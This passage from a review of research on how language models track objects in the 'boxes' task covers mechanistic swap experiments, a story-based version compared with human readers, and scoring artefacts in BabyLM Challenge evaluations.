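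The researchers suggest that examples in the prompt may also change how some models process removals. Without solved examples, Code Llama suppressed an object removed from another box more strongly when that box was close to the queried one in the text. With two examples, this distance effect largely disappeared, although it remained in Gemma-2-9B. They report results on the new test items only for models that received no examples, so the failure rates might differ with a better prompt.

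### What a linear probe could miss

The low scores of the all-boxes probes don't prove that the models keep no record. Besides the usual limits of linear probes, each probe reads only a single token, and a model might spread its record across the text, with every operation storing a small part. Tang and colleagues looked for an accumulated record of removals at the box numbers, but the probes did little better than guessing. That makes a record in one place unlikely, though the model could still assemble one from many places.

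In one sense, the researchers describe such a scattered record. The relevant facts remain where the text mentioned them, and the model combines them when the question arrives. The experiments provide evidence against the model keeping a single, continually updated list of boxes, but much less evidence about whether this approach can give right answers in harder texts.

### A swap that names only the boxes

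In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested the same question with transplants instead of relying on probes. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction then swaps the items in Boxes S and R, and the model must say what Box R contains. The instruction names the boxes but not the objects, so the last-mention rule gives "rabbit" when the right answer is "sock".

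The study tested four instruction-tuned models: two from Google's Gemma family, with 9 and 12 billion weights, and two from Meta's Llama family, with 3 and 8 billion. An answer counted as correct if the model ranked the right object above the other candidates. Both Gemma models got every question right, while the Llama models got 71% (3B) and 99% (8B). The three larger models clearly did more than look for the last clause about an object.

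In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, transplanting activations from another text at the end of the swap sentence mainly affected the answers about one box. If the model had updated all the boxes as soon as it read the swap, those activations would have contained the complete new arrangement, and the transplant should have changed the answers about all three. A transplant at the end of the prompt, after the question, affected all three more strongly and consistently.

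Other transplants showed that information about the sock travelled to the answer directly from the initial description, without passing through an updated version of Box R. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model leaves the original pairs unchanged and, when asked about Box R, uses the swap to redirect the lookup from the rabbit's position to the sock's. With only 38 of its 672 attention heads active, the model still reached 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

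Oh and Demberg present this as agreeing with Tang and colleagues' finding that models combine the facts only after the question. It also shows, as the base version couldn't, that a model without a running record can still handle an operation that doesn't name its objects, so it can do more than search for names. However, the evidence covers only one relevant swap. The researchers got consistent results with more boxes and an extra, distracting swap, but they leave longer series of swaps and the operations "put" and "remove" to future work.

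There appear to be no independent tests of global removal and no results for newer models on the three new item types. Both studies used short, formulaic texts, and Drożdż and Heilbron leave open whether models use the same mechanisms or simpler strategies when they read more natural stories.

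## 2026: Story versions, small models and human readers

Kim and Schuster reply to the objection that the boxes task exceeds human memory by arguing that models can look back at the text, like a reader who can reread the page. This reply applies only to texts that fit in a model's context window, the most text it can process at once, and they kept their texts within that limit.

It also doesn't answer Drożdż and Heilbron's complaint that the task is more like a puzzle than ordinary reading, since a person with the page in hand would still have to work through it step by step. They rewrote the test as short stories, gave it to people and models, and conclude that a model with 410 million weights already tracks objects as well as people do. That model is about a seventeenth the size of DeepSeek-Coder 7B, the smallest model they count as having passed the boxes task.

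### Stories about tidying a room

In every story, somebody tidies a room, puts objects into a bag, a box, a basket or a drawer, and then does something irrelevant, such as taking a sip of water. A program fills in the names, objects and places, so no model can have seen the exact stories in training. The stories come in five levels of complexity.

| Level | Objects | Places | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
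| 1 | 1 | 1 | the object goes into one place |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | the object then moves to another place |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | both objects move |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | the moves are interleaved |
| 5 (models only) | 4 | 4 | a fourth object also moves |

In one level 4 story, Anna puts a postcard into the box. She notices a scarf in the basket, moves it to the drawer, finds a watch there, and puts the watch into the box. The question might be where the postcard, the scarf or the watch is. The answer is a single word, whereas the boxes task requires the complete set of objects in a place.

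There are two ways to answer. In the free format, people type a location and models generate one, and a model's response counts as correct if it contains the right word. In the choice format, people pick one of two options. For models, the researchers add two different endings to the story and compare their probabilities. If Dora's photo is in the bag, one ending has her take it from the bag and put it into the drawer, and the other has her take it from the drawer and put it into the box. The score of an ending with tokens w₁ to wₙ is

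log P(w₁ | story) + log P(w₂ | story, w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | story, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

and the model is right if the correct ending scores higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

### What people remembered

Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. Each person had up to 40 seconds to read a story, then 15 seconds to read the question and answer it. They set these limits to capture the tracking that happens in ordinary reading, and to leave little time for taking notes or asking a chatbot. They also mixed in ten different stories with questions about general details, so that people wouldn't just look for locations.

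| Format | Level 1 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering freely | 87.2 | 65.0 | 75.3 |
| Choosing between two answers | 89.0 | 76.0 | 79.3 |

Each additional level reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 32%. In the choice format, though, the drop seems to come almost entirely after level 1. Given how many stories people read at each level, they must have averaged about 77% across levels 2 and 3, nearly the same as at level 4.

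The average for each format leaves out anyone who scored below 50% in it, which excluded seven people for free answers and five for choices. With everyone included, the averages would be at most about 72% and 76%, so the exclusions slightly raise the human scores that the models are compared with.

Even so, the human baseline is not very high. People were wrong more than one time in ten at level 1, where the story mentions one object and one place and nothing changes afterwards. Since there was no change to lose track of, haste and inattention are more likely causes, and they probably also account for some of the errors at higher levels.

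This is also the opposite of the comparison that Kim and Schuster call fair. Drożdż and Heilbron report that large models exceed human performance, but the story apparently disappeared before the question came up, so people had to rely on memory while the models could look back at every word. Most people would presumably find the scarf in a six-sentence story if they could reread it. The result is informative about how much people retain from a quick reading, but it doesn't show that the models understand stories better. No formal test of people on the boxes texts themselves has turned up.

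### What the models scored

The researchers tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and four sizes of OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. The training data for both families is public. For comparison, the researchers also tested two larger models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. In each format, every model answered 50 questions for each of 11 combinations of level and queried object, for a total of 550.

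| | Choosing, % correct | Answering freely, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, levels 1 to 4 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| Pythia 70M | 53.5 | |
| Pythia 12B | 89.6 | |
| OLMo 2 1B | 88.5 | |
| OLMo 2 1B, instruction-tuned | 78.0 | 55.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B, instruction-tuned | | 65.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B, instruction-tuned | | 93.5 |

Pythia improved with every increase in size. Drożdż and Heilbron show the 410M model's score only in a chart, but if human level means about 79%, the first sixfold increase in size, up to that model, added about 26 of the 36 points between the smallest and largest Pythia. The next thirtyfold increase added only about ten. The trend in OLMo 2 was less regular. Without instruction tuning, the 32B model did worse than the 13B one in the choice format, which the researchers attribute to changes in its training. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 were close to perfect at every level.

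The claim of human-level performance holds only for the choice format. When the models had to produce an answer, even the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 13B scored almost ten points below the human average, though it is more than 30 times the size of the 410M Pythia. Models without instruction tuning scored at or below chance.

Drożdż and Heilbron attribute this gap to what each format demands. An untuned model may not respond to a question even if it has the information. Instruction tuning raised free-answer accuracy by as much as 52.4 points but did not improve accuracy in the choice format, where the 1B model's score fell by more than ten points. They conclude that the ability exists before tuning, and that tuning mainly helps a model express it.

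That is a good reason to use the choice format with small models, but the format is also easier. The model has to rank the right place above only one wrong place, whereas in a free answer it has to rank it above three. If a model ranked the right place above any given wrong one 79% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would rank the right place above all three only about half the time (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). A model that scores 79% on pairs can therefore still give many wrong free answers.

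Similar scores also don't show that people and models make the same mistakes, because the choice format allows only one kind of error and the researchers did not compare errors in free answers.

### What the controls rule out

A model might guess where an object is from where such objects are usually kept. The researchers therefore wrote one set of stories with invented words, such as "kel" for "key" and "pothlard" for "postcard", and another with things that nobody would put in a drawer, including a volcano, a kidney and happiness. The models assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower than the standard stories, yet accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that on the standard version. The scores therefore do not come from general knowledge about keys and drawers.

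The control does not rule out shortcuts that work for every noun. For example, a rule that finds the last clause about the key works just as well for the kel. The human participants read only the standard stories.

A second control varies which object the question is about. If people remembered the end of a story best, they would do better on objects mentioned late. The object's position had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.10), and the effect of complexity remained after the researchers controlled for position. They report this analysis only for people, so it doesn't show whether the models favour recent mentions.

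It also does not fully separate complexity from length, although Drożdż and Heilbron claim that it does. A story with more objects is always longer, and no simple story is padded to the length of a complex one. Adding a few sentences about the weather to a level 1 story would test this more directly.

### Shortcuts in the printed examples

The paper's appendix includes one pair of endings for each of the 11 combinations. Drożdż and Heilbron don't analyse these pairs for shortcuts, so the following counts and estimates are not theirs. The counts and estimates are based on only 11 of the 550 examples.

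In three pairs, the wrong ending takes the object from a place the story never mentioned. In the pair about Dora's photo, for example, the wrong ending uses a drawer, but the story mentions only the bag. A model could reject that ending just because "drawer" is a new word. At level 1, every wrong ending must use an unmentioned place, because the story mentions only one place.

Other rules go further. The table shows how each would score on the 11 pairs, with guesses for the pairs it doesn't settle. The "starting place" is the place the object is taken from in an ending.

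| Rule for choosing an ending | Right | Can't decide | Wrong | Expected score, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a starting place the story never mentioned | 3 | 8 | 0 | 64 |
| Prefer the last place mentioned in the story | 6 | 4 | 1 | 73 |
| Prefer any place the object has ever been in | 9 | 2 | 0 | 91 |
| Last-mention rule | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last-mention rule solves every pair because the queried object's final location is always stated in the story. The queried object moves at most once after its location is first given, whereas a box in the original task may undergo seven operations. The higher levels add other objects to remember, but no more moves of the queried object.

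The third rule is more troubling because it ignores the order of events, so it requires binding but no updating. Only two of the printed pairs have a wrong ending that starts from a place the object has left, so only those two test whether a model has discarded outdated information. In one, Emma moves a wallet from the bag to the box, and in the wrong ending the wallet is taken from the bag.

The printed pairs are consistent with the program picking the wrong starting place at random from the three alternatives. If it does, about a quarter of all trials contain such a test, and the third rule would score about 88% overall. That is close to Pythia 12B's 89.6% and well above the human average, so a model could reach human level on these stories without being able to update a location.

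The smallest model, Pythia 70M, got 53.5%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on 550 questions. This is some evidence against the simplest explanations. It suggests that the right endings are not more likely regardless of the story. It also suggests that the model did not consistently reject unmentioned places, since that alone should have brought it to about 64%. The model might still have rejected them at level 1 and guessed everywhere else, which would give 54.5%.

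A model that applied the third rule perfectly also wouldn't show the effect of complexity, because it would never fail at level 1 or on an object that stays where somebody first put it. OLMo 2 1B lost 18 points as the stories became more complex, perhaps because it had difficulty tracking real changes or because it confused which object belonged to which place when there were four of each. The near-perfect scores of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 are harder to attribute to a shortcut, because a model must usually rank an object's new place above its old one to get them.

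The small models' scores would be much easier to interpret if the wrong ending always started from the object's previous place and both endings finished in the same place. In every printed pair the endings finish in different places, so the probability of the last word also affects the score. It would also help to add stories in which somebody moves a bag's contents without naming them, because these would defeat the last-mention rule. Nothing ever leaves the room, so the stories can't test for the global removal that Tang and colleagues found on the boxes task.

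The stories therefore show that a small model can connect an object with a place in fairly ordinary prose, and that the result depends heavily on how this is measured. They don't show that the artificial style of the boxes task held small models back, because the question, the number of changes and the scoring also differ. The role of code remains open too, since the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 includes some.

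### The boxes task in the BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge keeps the boxes texts but lets models choose between answers, which is one way to separate the effect of scoring from the effect of style. In this yearly competition, entrants train language models on roughly as much language as a person encounters while growing up, with a limit of 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. The organisers added the boxes task in 2025, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) also lists it among the official tasks for 2026.

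Models this small can't do the task in its original form. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on so little data don't reliably learn from a prompt, so solved examples would help little. Instead, the model is given five possible answers, and the one it assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for papers for this year's competition, keeps the general method of comparing the probabilities of texts.

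The wrong answers are better designed than the wrong endings in the stories. Some repeat the box's earlier contents, which catches a model that copies the initial description. Others give a neighbouring box's contents or the result of the latest operation, or add, remove or swap objects at random. If Box 2 started with the apple and the key, then received the book and lost the apple, a model must rank "the key and the book" above answers such as "the apple and the key".

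Scores are low. Charpentier and colleagues report them only as training curves, on axes that run from about 10% to 40% for the 100-million-word track and from about 20% to 60% for the 10-million-word track. In *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025), by Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, a model trained on sequences of 256 tokens scored 32.42%, and longer sequences did not steadily improve the score.

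In the 100-million-word track, and less clearly in the smaller one, accuracy starts high, falls, and then rises again. This is odd, because a model that has seen almost no text should not yet have any entity-tracking ability to lose.

*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) found a probable reason while testing whether a small model learns better if some of its words start with information from pictures. Early in training, one group of models with this visual information was 17 points ahead on the boxes task. But untrained models already scored about 42%, more than twice the rate for guessing, and their scores fell as training went on. The models with visual information were ahead only because they took about 1,000 steps longer to lose this initial score, which did not come from training.

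Bylinina attributes the 42% to the length of the answers and the frequency of their words. The effect of length is easy to see in an idealised untrained model that gives every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability. Each token then adds

ln(1/50,000) ≈ −10.8

to an answer's score. If every word is one token, "the key" gets −21.6 and "the key and the book" gets −54.1. The shortest answer wins, whatever the text says. Such a model beats 20% if the correct answer is the shortest of the five more than a fifth of the time.

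The results by number of operations are also very unlikely to reflect tracking. At every stage of training, Bylinina's models scored lowest on questions about boxes that no operation had affected and highest on questions with five operations. Questions about unaffected boxes should be the easiest, because copying is enough, and every study with free answers has found the opposite pattern to Bylinina's. Bylinina concludes that researchers should treat such scores as an artefact of the method.

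That conclusion applies to masked models, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Left-to-right models may have a similar problem. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, for example, Velasco and Roque (2025) also add up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. Finding out how much of a score such as 32.42% comes from answer length requires running an untrained copy of the same model, which takes very little computing time.

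The same doubt affects comparisons between models. Charpentier and colleagues mention an entry in which splitting words into meaningful parts improved entity tracking by about 40%. This may have helped the model follow the text, but it also changed the number of tokens in each answer, which could by itself change the ranking of the five answers. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports entity tracking only as a supplementary result because it appears noisier than other tests.

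This is a missed opportunity to test whether models need to train on code to track entities. The standard BabyLM training text contains no programs, only speech to children, other conversations, children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. If a model trained only on this text clearly tracked the boxes, code could not be necessary. A failure would be much weaker evidence that code is necessary, because the model could have failed from having too little text. Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as much.
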